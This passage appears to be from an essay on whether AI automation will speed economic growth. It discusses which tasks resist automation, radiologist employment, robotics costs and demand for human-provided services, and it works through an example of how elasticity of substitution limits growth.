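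One of his examples is already partly out of date. He writes in the essay that computers can invert matrices at great speed but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, so choosing what to test is no longer clearly work that only people can do. The model didn't choose which problems to study, so part of the example still holds.

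Radiology is a better example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that radiologists also do other tasks, which become more valuable when reading scans gets cheaper. The same outcome would occur if hospitals or regulators didn't allow AI to read scans alone, so this is consistent with a low elasticity of substitution between tasks but doesn't measure that elasticity.

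### Physical and personal work

Jones's list of tasks that may resist automation for several decades also includes running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of the listed tasks growth requires, and says that robot software can now learn about as well as people, leaving ordinary hardware engineering as the main obstacle. The research cited in the post shows that robots can do some delicate tasks, but not that they can do them more cheaply than people in ordinary homes and on building sites. The defence of the past estimates is therefore stronger for physical work than for cognitive work. If robots remain expensive, people would still do much of the economy's physical work even with excellent AI, and the low cross-task estimates would continue to matter.

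Personal services raise a different problem, because customers might still want a person even if a machine could do the task perfectly. Jones notes that chess between people is more popular than ever, even though a phone can beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls such products "human-intrinsic" and gives the example of a concert that people enjoy partly because the performers are human. Restrepo doubts that people would always prefer a human if the machine were much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch.

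Both views are plausible for different services. Patients care more about the result of their treatment than about who provides it, while in sport the human effort is much of the product. How much services like sport limit growth depends on consumers' elasticity of substitution between them and everything else. Suppose that services only people can provide start with 10% of spending and never become more productive, while productivity in everything else grows by 10% a year. Total growth starts at 9%. With an elasticity of 2, it approaches 10%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the human services account for 55% of spending after fifty years and total growth falls to 4.5%, which is still more than twice the historical rate. After a hundred years, they account for 93% of spending and growth falls to 0.7%.
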